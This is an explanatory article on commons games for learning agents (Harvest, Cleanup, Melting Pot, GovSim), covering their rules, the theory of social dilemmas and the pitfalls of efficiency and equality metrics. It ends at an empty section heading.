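# Reinforcement learning in commons games, and how equality, peace and sustainability are measured

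## Shared resources and agents that learn by trial and error

A commons game is a simulated world in which several agents harvest a shared resource that regrows only if they leave enough of it unharvested. The agents are computer programs that observe their surroundings and choose actions. In most studies they start out knowing nothing about the game and improve by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a program receives a numerical reward for some outcomes and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more of it. Researchers use these games to find out when a group of self-interested learners ruins its resource and when the group sustains it. They also measure how much the agents harvest in total, how evenly they share it, how long the harvest lasts and how much they fight. The problem is much older than these simulations, and most of the vocabulary comes from economics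 and political science.

### Common-pool resources

It is hard to keep people from using a common-pool resource, and whatever one person takes is no longer available to others. Fisheries, pastures, forests and groundwater basins are the usual examples. In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) also included bridges, parking garages and mainframe computers. What economists call public goods, such as weather forecasts, are also hard to withhold from people, but they can't be overused because one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else.

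A renewable resource has a stock, which is the amount present, and a flow, which is the amount that regrows in a given period. If a lake holds 1,000 fish and the population grows by a tenth each year, its users can take 100 fish a year indefinitely. If they take 200 in one year, the stock falls to 900 and the next year's flow falls to 90. The resource lasts as long as average withdrawals do not exceed average replenishment.

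Ostrom calls taking units from a resource, such as drawing water from an irrigation canal, "appropriation", and building or maintaining the resource, such as clearing the canal, "provision". Ostrom also counts limiting the harvest to preserve the stock as a provision problem, so the distinction is not sharp. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the commons game with learning agents, treats over-harvesting as an appropriation problem and leaves provision out.

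### The argument that users will ruin what they share

In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, the economist H. Scott Gordon (1954) traced overfishing to the fact that the sea yields no economic rent, meaning a surplus over the cost of fishing it. The sole owner of a lake would stop adding boats once another boat brought in less than it cost. On the open sea, any surplus attracts more boats until the surplus is gone. A fisher also gains nothing by leaving fish in the water, since somebody else may catch them by tomorrow. *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* describes Gordon's model as a few equations for the cost and revenue of fishing at each level of effort, solved for a static equilibrium.

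The best-known version is *The Tragedy of the Commons*, by the biologist Garrett Hardin (1968). Hardin pictured a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds, which Hardin put at nearly +1, but bears only a fraction of the −1 from overgrazing, because all the herdsmen share the damage. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) point out that Gordon and another economist, Anthony Scott, are usually credited with stating the theory first, and that Hardin mentions neither.

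Read literally, Hardin's figures leave the group about even, because the herders' shares of the damage add up to 1, about what the owner gains. A tragedy requires the total damage to exceed the gain. Suppose one more cow earns its owner 1 but does 0.2 of damage to each of ten herders, including the owner, through lost grass. The owner gains 0.8 overall, but the group loses 1 because the damage totals 2. If all ten herders add a cow, each earns 1 and bears 2 in damage, ending up 1 worse off than if nobody had added one.

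More generally, suppose a cow earns its owner *b* and costs each of *N* herders *c*. Adding the cow benefits the owner if *b* is greater than *c*, and harms the group if *b* is less than *N* times *c*. When both are true, the herders face a social dilemma, a situation in which each individual gains from a choice that leaves the whole group worse off. With the numbers above, a group of five herders would break even and any larger group would lose.

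Game theorists call the end point a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing alone. An equilibrium need not be good for any of the players. Ten herders who have each added a cow are in equilibrium, because a herder who takes the extra cow back while the other nine keep theirs goes from −1 to −1.8. Adding the cow is better by 0.8 whatever the others do, which makes it a dominant strategy.

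The smallest version, which Ostrom describes, has two herders sharing a meadow that can feed a fixed number of animals. If both keep to half that number, each earns 10. If both graze as many as they like, each earns nothing. If only one overgrazes, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and its only equilibrium is for both to overgraze and earn nothing.

Hardin saw two solutions, private property or "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", by which he meant taxes and enforceable laws. Many later writers went further and concluded that a central government had to take control of shared resources.

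### Communities that govern what they share

Ostrom accepted that the trap exists but objected to treating its constraints as permanent. Prisoners in separate cells cannot change the terms the district attorney sets, whereas herders who use the same meadow every year can talk, agree on limits, watch each other and pay someone to settle disputes.

The fishery at Alanya in Turkey is one of Ostrom's cases. About 100 fishers worked there, and by the early 1970s competition for the best spots had led to violence and rising costs. Members of the local cooperative arrived at a working system after more than ten years of trial and error. Every September they list the usable fishing sites, spaced so that one boat's nets do not block the next, and the licensed fishers draw lots for them. Each boat moves one site east every day from September to January, and one site west every day from January to May,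 so that everybody gets a turn at the good sites as the fish migrate. Enforcement takes almost no effort, because a fisher whose turn it is at a good site will be there that morning and will notice an intruder.

In the Swiss mountain village of Törbel, a regulation of 1517 forbade any citizen to send more cows to the summer pasture than that citizen could feed over the winter. A local official fined offenders and kept half of each fine. Checking was simple because the villagers had to count the cows anyway to divide the cheese. The anthropologist Robert Netting, who did fieldwork in Törbel, writes in *Unequal Commoners and Uncommon Equity* (1993) that the village has had written rules since 1483, that these rules shut out non-citizens, and that European community grazing lands of this kind were never open access. Hardin's argument concerns a pasture "open to all", not one that a defined group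 owns together. Confusing the two can do damage. Ostrom cites Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India, where governments nationalised village forests but could not police them, and so turned forests with limited access into ones that anybody could exploit.

Ostrom could not find particular rules that worked everywhere, but she did find eight broader conditions that the lasting arrangements had in common. It is clear who may use the resource and where its boundaries lie. The rules suit local conditions, and most of the people they bind have a say in changing them. Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users. Penalties start low and rise for repeat offenders, and there is a quick and inexpensive way to settle conflicts. The government recognises the users' right to make their own rules. Large systems are built in layers from smaller ones.

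Ostrom drew these conditions from cases she picked because they were informative, and the book says they are not a random sample. Each case involves a renewable resource within a single country and between 50 and 15,000 people who depend heavily on it. The conditions have held up fairly well since. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed more than 100 studies that tested them, and about two-thirds confirmed that robust systems meet most of the conditions and failed systems do not. The over-use argument is therefore sound for people who cannot communicate or make rules, but it poorly predicts the behaviour of people who can.

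### Why researchers turned to learning agents

For decades, most experiments on the commons asked each participant to choose only how much to take. Researchers liked this design because game theory makes a precise prediction for such a choice, which they could compare with what people did. But these games have no physical space, so players can't defend a patch or take turns at a good spot. If players choose only once, the games also leave out change over time. And a player who calculates the equilibrium in advance has nothing to discover, whereas the fishers of Alanya learned through a decade of failed attempts.

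Later laboratory experiments used something like a video game, in which each participant steers a figure around a field and collects a resource that regrows. Some groups divided the field into territories, which could not have shown up in experiments where people only chose how much to take. But researchers could no longer predict behavior with the standard tools of game theory. Perolat and colleagues proposed using simulated learners instead, by putting agents in a world with space and time, letting them all learn from experience, and observing what sort of society emerges. They saw this model as just as much a simplification as game theory, but one that simplifies different things and so may reveal different possibilities.

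### States, rewards and policies

The formal setting is a partially observed Markov game. At each step the world is in some state, for example the positions of all the agents and all the remaining apples. Each agent sees only part of the state, such as a window of squares around itself, and chooses an action. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and all the agents' actions, which is what "Markov" means. Each agent receives its own reward, a number such as 1 for an apple and 0 for anything else. An agent's policy is its rule for acting, which assigns a probability to each action for every observation.

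One play of the game from start to finish is an episode, often 1,000 steps, and the sum of an agent's rewards over the episode is its return. Agents usually learn to maximise a discounted version of that sum,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later is worth relative to one now.

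The discount factor γ matters a good deal in a commons. Suppose an agent can eat one apple now or leave it and collect two later. With γ at 0.99, waiting earns more discounted reward if the two apples arrive within 68 steps. With γ at 0.9, they must arrive within 6 steps. An agent with a low discount factor can therefore strip an orchard that no other agent uses and still be doing what its training rewards.

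In Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate Q(o, a), for every observation o and action a, of the discounted return from taking a and acting as well as possible afterwards. When it takes the action, receives reward r and sees a new observation o′, it moves Q(o, a) a small way towards r + γ max Q(o′, b), where the maximum is over all next actions b. This target is a slightly better-informed estimate because it includes one real reward. If the old estimate was 2, the reward 1, the best next value 3 and γ 0.99, the target is 3.97, and a step of one-tenth takes the estimate to about 2.2. Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it acts at random, because it cannot learn the value of actions it never tries. A game seen as pixels has far too many observations to list, so Perolat and colleagues used a deep Q-network, in which a neural network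 supplies the estimates.

Policy-gradient learning adjusts the policy directly instead of learning a table of values. The policy is typically a neural network that turns an observation into probabilities for the actions. After some play, the algorithm compares the return that followed each action with a baseline, which is roughly the return the agent could have expected from that position. If the return was higher, the algorithm changes the network's weights to make the action more likely in similar situations, and if it was lower, less likely. The change is larger when the return is further from the baseline. Because single episodes are noisy, many versions train a second network to predict the baseline. These are called actor-critic methods, where the actor is the policy and the critic is the second network. A policy trained this way can stay random where that is useful, while a Q-learner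 acts randomly only through its ε.

### Several learners at once

Both methods come from the study of a single agent in a world whose rules don't change. The guarantee that basic Q-learning's estimates will settle on the right values requires the probability of each outcome of an action in a given state to stay the same throughout training. A lone agent in an orchard meets that condition. Adding a second learner breaks it, because the outcome of an action then depends partly on what the other agent does next, and that agent's policy changes as it learns.

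In the earlier example of an apple left to become two, waiting is a good investment if the neighbours wander at random and rarely come by. Once they have learned to head for ripe apples and take them half the time, the expected yield of waiting falls to one apple later, which is no better than one apple now. The trees have not changed, but the first agent's estimates are out of date because they describe how its neighbours used to behave. As it corrects them and starts grabbing apples itself, its neighbours' estimates become out of date too. Perolat and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks the Markov assumption behind their algorithm. The effect also appears in their results, where a single agent's returns rose steadily with training, but more learning in a group did not reliably bring higher returns.

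Perolat and colleagues used the algorithm anyway, as have many others. Agents that each learn from their own reward and treat everyone else as part of the environment are called independent learners. More elaborate methods have better guarantees, but they cover special cases, such as two players with exactly opposed interests, or give the agents knowledge of the game's rules that a newcomer to a fishery would not have. Whether independent learners suffice depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants the best possible joint harvest has good reason to use another method. Perolat and colleagues wanted to describe what happens when self-interested learners meet, so the shifting environment was part of what they set out to study.

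## The commons games used in experiments

### The 2017 commons game

Perolat and colleagues' commons game takes place on a walled two-dimensional grid, where apples grow on certain squares. Twelve agents typically share the grid, and apples are their only source of reward. Each agent sees the 20 rows of squares in front of it and 10 squares to either side. It appears blue in its own view and all the others appear red, so it can't tell the others apart by colour.

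At every step an agent picks one of eight actions. It can step forward, backward, left or right, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a time-out beam, which is known as tagging. The beam is 5 squares wide, and Perolat and colleagues give its length as 20 squares in one place and 10 in another. Any agent in its path is removed from the game for 25 steps. Neither agent loses points, but the target can't harvest while it is gone, and the tagger spends time chasing and aiming. The episode ends after 1,000 steps, and the orchard returns to its initial state.

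The regrowth rule creates the dilemma. At each step, the chance that an empty apple site grows a new apple depends on how many apples are within a distance of 2, which on a grid means the 12 closest squares. The chance is 0 if there are no apples nearby, 0.01 if there are one or two, 0.05 if there are three or four, and 0.1 if there are more than four. The average wait is 1 divided by this chance, so an empty site refills after 10 steps on average if it has more than four apples nearby, but after 100 if it has only one or two. In a patch with no apples left, nothing grows until the next episode.

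The flow depends on the stock, as in an isolated patch of five sites in the shape of a plus sign, where every site is within reach of the other four.

| Apples left standing | Chance of regrowth at each empty site | Expected new apples per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | no empty sites | 0 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that has this patch to itself does best by leaving three apples uneaten and eating each new one as it appears. That yields an apple every 10 steps, or about 100 over an episode. If it leaves only one apple, it gets about 40, and if it eats all five at once, it gets 5. If a second agent is nearby, though, that agent may eat the three apples the first one leaves.

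Perolat and colleagues drew six maps. On the smallest, a single agent moving at random sometimes eats all the apples. The large open map has too many apples for one agent to eat them all, but several agents together easily can. Three more maps have the same apples in the same places and differ only in their walls. One has regions with a single entrance each, one adds two entrances to each region, and one has no inner walls. Comparing these three maps isolates the effect of being able to keep others out. The sixth map packs the apples more tightly in one corner, where they regrow faster.

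### Harvest and its fines

The commons game is modelled on laboratory experiments in which people could pay a fee to take points away from another participant. Perolat and colleagues replaced this fine with a time-out because they thought it more realistic for a punishment to have effects inside the game and not only on the score. A year later, *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) brought the fine back in a version called Harvest. It has five agents, each of which sees a 15-by-15-square window. An agent that hits another with the beam loses 1 point and the target loses 50, while an agent that misses loses no points. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) used the same game and gives its playable area as 38 by 16 squares.

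A time-out stops its target from harvesting for 25 steps, which eases pressure on the orchard even if the target learns nothing. A fined agent can keep picking apples immediately, so a fine helps the orchard only if the agent learns to behave differently. Each fine also lowers the group's total reward by 51 points, the equivalent of 51 apples, so a group that fines heavily can eat plenty of apples and still end up with a low total. For this reason, Hughes and colleagues reported apples eaten separately from total reward.

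In Harvest, the chance that an apple regrows depends on how many apples are nearby. It is 0 with none, 0.005 with one, 0.02 with two, and 0.05 with three or more. The starting layout links patches through a few key apples, and a sustainable policy has to leave those apples alone and pick from the denser areas.

A third set of rules comes from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games from the AI company DeepMind. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes three maps called Commons Harvest, each for seven players with a view of 11 by 11 squares and a beam that removes its target. The open map has no inner walls, so a patch survives only if everyone who passes leaves some apples. The closed map puts the apples in rooms with one entrance, which a single agent can defend. An agent that holds a room is in effect its sole owner, which splits the group's problem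 into several easier ones. In the partnership map the rooms have two entrances, so two agents have to guard the apples together and each has to trust the other not to overharvest. The paper notes that agents could also take turns in the rooms, much as the fishers of Alanya rotate their sites, but the researchers had never seen agents learn to do so.

Apples regrow much more slowly in Melting Pot, where the chance of regrowth per step is 0.001 with one apple nearby, 0.005 with two, and 0.025 with three or more. The table gives the average number of steps an apple takes to regrow under each set of rules.

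| Apples nearby | Commons game (2017) | Harvest (2018) | Melting Pot 2.0 (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | never | never |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 200 |
| 3 or 4 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 5 or more | 10 | 20 | 40 |

In Melting Pot, a site with only one apple nearby takes, on average, the length of a typical episode to refill. A mistake that does little harm in the 2017 game can destroy a patch in Melting Pot, so scores from different versions are not comparable even when the games look alike.

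### Cleanup, a public-goods game

Researchers often pair Harvest with a second game, Cleanup, which Hughes and colleagues call a public-goods dilemma because somebody has to make a personal sacrifice to supply a shared resource. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field that gets its water from a river some distance away. At each step, more waste appears in the river with probability 0.5, until waste covers 40% of it. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and they stop growing at the maximum level of waste. Every episode starts with the river just past that point, so no apples grow until an agent leaves the field to clean the river. Cleaning earns no reward, and the agents in the field collect the apples that grow as a result.

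An agent can cooperate in Harvest by doing nothing. If five agents stood still for a whole episode, the orchard would stay full, whereas in Cleanup no apples would grow. Testing a method on both games is useful because one that merely makes agents passive may appear to produce cooperation in Harvest but will fail in Cleanup.

The rules of Cleanup also vary. Hughes and colleagues used five agents and the same fine as in Harvest. The Melting Pot version has seven players and a beam that removes its target for 50 steps. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), agents lose 1 point for cleaning, and the penalty beam takes 50 points and removes the target for 25 steps.

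### The GovSim fishery

In the grid games, an agent has to learn to find apples before it can learn to leave some unpicked. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) removes the need to search in GovSim, a simulation for language models, which are programs that read and write text. The agents receive the rules in writing, decide only how much to take, and can talk to each other.

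In the fishery scenario, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, and the simulation carries out all the choices at once. The agents then learn what the others took and have a discussion. At the end of the month the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and fishing ends. A full run lasts 12 months.

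Piatti and colleagues define the sustainability threshold as the largest total catch that leaves next month's stock no smaller than this month's. Because the remaining fish double, the threshold is half the stock. The group can take 50 tons from a full lake, since the other 50 grow back to 100. That is 10 tons per agent each month, or 120 tons each over the year. If the agents empty the lake in the first month, they get 20 tons each on average and nothing afterwards.

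Taking slightly too much each month soon empties the lake. If each agent takes 11 tons a month instead of 10, the group catches 55 tons in the first month, and the 45 left grow to 90. The second month's catch leaves 35, which grow to 70, and the third leaves 15, which grow to 30. In the fourth month the agents take the last 30 tons, and they finish with an average of 39 tons each instead of 120. The maximum is 130 each, which a group could reach if it knew the game would end after month 12 and emptied the lake that month.

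GovSim has two other scenarios with the same arithmetic. In one, shepherds graze sheep on a 100-hectare pasture, and each sheep eats a hectare of grass a month. In the other, factory owners share a river, and each pallet of goods they make pollutes 1% of its water. All three scenarios treat the resource as a single stock, whereas an orchard can permanently lose one patch while others thrive. Agents have no territory to defend and no beams to fire, so they can influence each other only through what they take and what they say.

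### Schelling diagrams and the definition of a dilemma

Cooperation was easy to define for the herders because each made a single choice. An agent in Harvest makes 1,000 choices per episode, and picking one apple is neither cooperation nor defection in itself. Hughes and colleagues therefore sort entire policies into a cooperative set and a defecting set, treat each agent as having chosen a policy from one of them, and work out the reward from each choice.

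A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, shows whether a player gets a higher return by cooperating or defecting, given the number of other players who cooperate. That number, *k*, is on the horizontal axis and runs from 0 to *N* − 1 in a game with *N* players. One curve, *c*(*k*), shows the average return of a player who cooperates, and the other, *d*(*k*), shows the average return of a player who defects.

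A game is a sequential social dilemma, where "sequential" means that it unfolds over many steps, if it meets three conditions:

1. Everyone does better when all cooperate than when all defect: *c*(*N* − 1) > *d*(0).
2. Cooperating with everyone else is better than being the only cooperator: *c*(*N* − 1) > *c*(0).
3. Defecting pays better than cooperating either when few others cooperate, which Hughes and colleagues call fear, or when many do, which they call greed, or in both cases. In symbols, *d*(*k*) > *c*(*k*) for small *k*, for large *k*, or for both.

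The ten herders in the earlier example meet all three conditions. If *k* of the other nine refrain from adding a cow, a herder who adds one gets 0.2*k* − 1, and one who refrains gets 0.2*k* − 1.8. The first two conditions hold because a herder gets 0 when everyone refrains, but −1 when everyone adds a cow and −1.8 when only that herder refrains. The third holds because both fear and greed are present. On the diagram, the payoffs form two parallel lines, with defection always 0.8 higher than cooperation.

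Some dilemmas involve only fear or only greed. In the stag hunt, which involves only fear, two hunters can catch a stag only together, and a hunter who expects the other to abandon the hunt does better chasing hares. If both trust each other, neither has a reason to defect. The game of chicken involves only greed. Two drivers race towards each other, and a driver who is sure that the other will swerve does best by driving on. Reassurance can solve a problem of fear, but it will not remove a temptation to exploit others who are cooperating.

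Hughes and colleagues add a narrower category, the intertemporal social dilemma, in which defecting is also the best choice over a short enough horizon. Harvest and Cleanup both qualify because collecting apples brings an immediate reward and the damage comes later. Agapiou and colleagues describe a mushroom game that is sequential but not intertemporal. Eating a red mushroom rewards only the eater and eating a blue one rewards only the other players, but both rewards are immediate.

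### Drawing the curves for games that agents must learn

Nobody can calculate these curves for Harvest by hand, so researchers have to estimate them from play. This requires agents that reliably cooperate, but self-interested learners tend not to cooperate in this game. Hughes and colleagues therefore changed the game. In Harvest, they prevented some agents from gathering apples in areas where few were left, so those agents could not strip a patch whatever they learned. The other agents could gather apples anywhere. Varying the number of restricted agents gives the returns of both kinds in every mix. In Cleanup, they forced some agents to free-ride by removing their ability to clean, and gave the rest a small share in the group's reward to encourage them to cooperate.

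The resulting diagrams met the conditions for a dilemma in both games. They show how much a group gains from restraint and how much the agents who practise it give up. They cannot show whether learners would ever discover restraint, because Hughes and colleagues imposed it. They also cover only one form of restraint, and agents that cooperated by dividing the orchard into territories would produce different curves.

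Perolat and colleagues had used Schelling diagrams a year earlier to compare agents that tag with agents that do not, and the curves changed shape during training. Late in training, taggers earned more than non-taggers whatever the others did, so the equilibrium was for everybody to tag. However, the average return was highest with seven non-taggers. A Schelling diagram of a learned game therefore depends on the agents' current skills as well as the rules of the game.

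Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, produced cooperators and defectors without changing the games' rules, by training one set of agents to maximise the whole group's reward and another to maximise their own. They then mixed the two and averaged the returns over 30 episodes. On all three Commons Harvest maps they found fear, meaning that an agent did better by cooperating if everyone else cooperated, but not if some of the others defected. On the open map, a single defector severely cut everyone else's returns because it took the last apple in patch after patch. On the closed map it took more than one, because a defector that had emptied one room still had to find its way into the other. In Clean Up they found greed instead, meaning that once enough agents were cleaning, the others gained by staying in the apple field. At least three agents had to clean before apples would grow.

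By this measure, Commons Harvest is more like a stag hunt than like the herders' pasture, where each herder always does better by defecting. But the curves also depend on how the cooperators were trained. Guo and colleagues observed that these agents tended to hold back from harvesting even when a defector was present, which makes them easy to exploit. If the cooperators had guarded their patches, the curves might have shown less reason to defect out of fear of being exploited.

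### Melting Pot, SocialJax and the number of runs

Agents that train together adapt to one another's habits, and a group that manages its orchard well may no longer do so when an unfamiliar agent joins. Melting Pot was designed to test for this. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first version, which had more than 80 test scenarios. Version 2.0 has over 250, based on more than 50 games. Researchers may train their agents in a game for as long as they like. In the test, the agents play the same game with others they did not encounter in training, and their score is their own average return. In one scenario on the open Commons Harvest map, for example, five of the agents under test share the orchard with two unfamiliar agents that tag readily and harvest unsustainably. To score well, the five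 have to harvest sparingly and keep the other two away from the apple patches.

Such tests take a lot of computing time. For the benchmark results in Melting Pot 2.0, Agapiou and colleagues trained every agent for a billion steps, with only three training runs per game for each learning method. On Guo and colleagues' hardware, one copy of the open Commons Harvest map runs at about 3,700 steps a second. At that rate, a billion steps take about 75 hours, not including the time needed for learning.

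SocialJax rewrites nine games, most of them from Melting Pot, to run on graphics processors. A single copy of the open map runs at about 1,200 steps a second, which is slower than the original. But 4,096 copies running side by side reach a total of about 790,000 steps a second and complete a billion steps in 21 minutes. Guo and colleagues report that training as a whole is at least 50 times faster than with the publicly available Melting Pot code. In a simple two-player coin-collecting game, training for a billion steps took under 3 hours, compared with about 150 hours with one standard training library and 1,300 with another.

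The comparison is rough. Guo and colleagues estimated the Melting Pot times from the measured speed instead of completing the runs. The two suites also give agents different inputs. Melting Pot supplies an 88-by-88-pixel image, while SocialJax supplies an 11-by-11 grid of codes, which takes much less processing. Researchers still get results sooner with SocialJax, but the factor of 50 does not measure the graphics processor's contribution alone.

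Speed matters because chance plays a large part in these games. Two training runs with identical settings can end differently, for instance because a different agent was the first to learn how to hold a territory. The standard error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. With three runs, it is 58% of the standard deviation between runs, so a moderate difference between two methods may well be due to chance. SocialJax can complete 50 runs of the coin game in the 150 hours that one would otherwise have taken, which reduces the standard error to 14% of the standard deviation.

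Each game in these suites has fixed rules, which agents can learn over a billion steps of training. The newest suite, *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), varies the rules. Apples have five possible colours and three stages of ripeness, and for each colour the suite randomly chooses which stage gives the most reward and which regrows fastest. This gives the harvest game alone about 60 million possible sets of rules. Agents are not told which set applies. Each has five trials of up to 400 steps to work it out while sharing the orchard with four others. So far the suite has been used to test language models, and training reinforcement learners to adapt to the hidden rules remains an open problem.

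## Measuring efficiency and equality

### Why one number is not enough

When an agent learns alone, or in a team whose members all receive one shared reward, its return shows how well it or the team is doing. In a commons game, each agent has its own return, and what raises one may lower another. Two groups of four agents can each collect 120 apples, even if every agent gets 30 in one group and a single agent gets all 120 in the other. In one 2026 simulation, a high total went almost entirely to one agent. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, warn that looking only at the total may mean treating a minority unfairly for the greater good.

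Perolat and colleagues concluded that no single number can adequately describe how a group is doing when its members' interests partly conflict, so they introduced four measures. Efficiency is how much reward the group earns, and equality is how evenly the agents share it. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards, which is later if the harvest lasts. Peace is the average number of agents not in a time-out.

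### Efficiency

The formula for efficiency adds up all the returns and divides by the length of the episode:

U = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / T

Researchers measure efficiency, *U*, by adding the returns *Rᵢ* of all *N* agents, dividing by the number of steps *T*, and averaging the result over episodes. If 12 agents collect 50 apples each in 1,000 steps, *U* is 0.6 apples per step.

Perolat and colleagues describe efficiency as an average over players, which would be 50 apples in this example, but their formula uses the group's total. Both versions rank groups in the same order if the groups are the same size and the episodes are equally long. They can disagree when group sizes differ. For example, six agents that collect 80 apples each have a lower U (0.48) than the twelve, but a higher average. The total is more useful for judging how well a group exploits its resource, and the average for judging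 how well off its members are.

In GovSim, the fishing simulation for language models, Piatti and colleagues compare the harvest with the best sustainable one:

u = 1 − max(0, T·f(0) − H) / (T·f(0))

*H* is the group's total harvest, *T* is the number of months and *f*(0) is the sustainability threshold of the full lake, which is 50 tons. The benchmark is therefore 12 × 50 = 600 tons, and for any smaller harvest *u* is *H* divided by 600. Five agents that each take 11 tons a month until the lake is empty catch 195 tons, an efficiency of 32.5%. A group that empties the lake in the first month gets 16.7%. Efficiency is capped at 100%, even for a group that takes 50 tons a month for 11 months and then empties the lake in the last month, for a total of 650 tons.

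A percentage is easier to interpret than 0.6 apples per step, but it requires knowing the best possible harvest. Calculating that harvest takes one multiplication for the lake, but is much harder for an orchard where twelve agents have to walk to apples that regrow at random. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) also uses a percentage, in a two-player board game where the best joint score is always 140.

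Efficiency also depends on which rewards the researchers count. Fines lower it, and changes to the rewards that agents learn from can raise it. If agents get a bonus for helping, for example, their group might look efficient just by collecting bonuses. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) avoids this by calculating all four metrics from the game's original rewards.

### Equality and the Gini coefficient

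Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that the Italian statistician Corrado Gini published in 1912:

E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

The double sum adds up the differences in return between every agent *i* and every agent *j*, so it counts each pair twice. If four agents all have the same return, every difference is 0 and E is 1. If the returns are 40, 0, 0 and 0, three pairs differ by 40. Counting each pair twice gives 240, the denominator is 2 × 4 × 40 = 320, and E is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

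When one agent has everything, equality is 1/*N* rather than 0. The minimum is therefore 0.5 with two agents and about 0.08 with twelve. This is because the Gini coefficient averages over all combinations of *i* and *j*, including each agent paired with itself, where the difference is always 0. When a single group gets everything, the coefficient is close to 1 only if there are many groups, though *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues, 2026) describes it as reaching 1.

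*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) replaces the *N* in the denominator with *N* − 1, which leaves out the self-pairings and makes the scale run from 0 to 1. Returns of 20, 10, 10 and 0 have an equality of 0.625 by the usual formula and 0.5 by this one. A score E from the usual formula converts to (N·E − 1) / (N − 1). An unconverted score of 0.5 is hard to interpret because it is the worst possible result for two agents, but among twelve it could mean that six share everything equally and six get nothing.

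The formula can give equality scores outside the range 0 to 1 when some returns are negative. Suppose two agents eat 30 apples each and one of them loses 50 points to a fine. Ignoring the small cost of imposing the fine, their returns are 30 and −20. The difference is 50 but the total is only 10, so the Gini coefficient is 100/40 = 2.5 and equality is −1.5. If the total is negative, equality can exceed 1, the score for perfect equality. For example, returns of 10 and −30 give an equality of 2. This could affect studies such as *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, which reports equality for a version of Cleanup with 50-point penalties.

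Adding a constant to every return removes the negative numbers, but the measured equality then depends on the constant. Returns of 30 and −20 have an equality of 0.88 after adding 100 to each, and 0.99 after adding 1,000. A better solution is to calculate equality from apples eaten and report fines separately. In the example, this gives an equality of 1 because both agents ate the same number of apples.

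The formula also fails when the total is zero, because it then divides by zero. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator to prevent this. As a result, a group in which nobody has anything counts as perfectly equal.

### Where equality can mislead

Doubling every return leaves the Gini coefficient unchanged, so equality doesn't measure how much there is to share. In Piatti and colleagues' 2024 tests of language models, groups of Claude 3 Haiku agents used up the resource in the first month of every run and ended with 20 units each. Groups of Claude 3 Opus agents sustained the resource for all 12 months in 47% of runs and averaged 58.5 units each. Equality was almost the same for both, at 91.0% for Haiku and 91.4% for Opus.

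Equality also doesn't depend on the order of events within an episode. Two agents may each finish with 40 apples if they take turns at a good patch, or if one occupies it for the whole first half while the other waits. Equality is 1 in both cases.

Equality over several episodes depends on whether researchers average the equality of each episode or calculate it from each agent's total returns. Suppose one of two agents takes all the apples in odd-numbered episodes and the other takes them all in even-numbered ones. Each episode has an equality of 0.5, so the average is 0.5, but equality calculated from the totals is 1. The average would also be 0.5 if one agent had taken all the apples in every episode, so it cannot distinguish rotation from a permanent monopoly. The fishers of Alanya would likewise look unequal on any single day, despite their rotation.

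Perolat and colleagues checked for lasting inequality by identifying the agent that did best in the first 1,000 episodes and following its rewards through the rest of training. Its lead faded on one map with walled regions but persisted on another where one region was richer than the others.

The remaining difficulty is that equality can stay high even when one agent does work that earns it no reward. If one agent in a five-agent game of Cleanup spends the whole episode cleaning the river and gets nothing, while the other four collect 100 apples each, equality is 0.8. A group with returns of 140, 100, 80, 60 and 20 has the same total, and every agent gets something, but its equality is lower, at 0.72. In general, if *k* of *N* agents share everything equally and the rest get nothing, equality is *k*/*N*, so one exploited agent in a group of ten lowers it only to 0.9.

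Equality depends only on returns, so its score can be perfect even when the work is unequal. For example, one agent might do all the cleaning but pick apples quickly enough to keep up with the others. Researchers have to record the work itself to detect this. Hughes and colleagues measured how much waste the agents cleared, and *Coordination Matters* (2026) includes the division of labour among the things to measure in cooperative games. Returns alone may not reveal unequal power either, and *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports a separate extraction rate for leaders in games where some agents have power over others.

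### Combining the size of the harvest with its distribution

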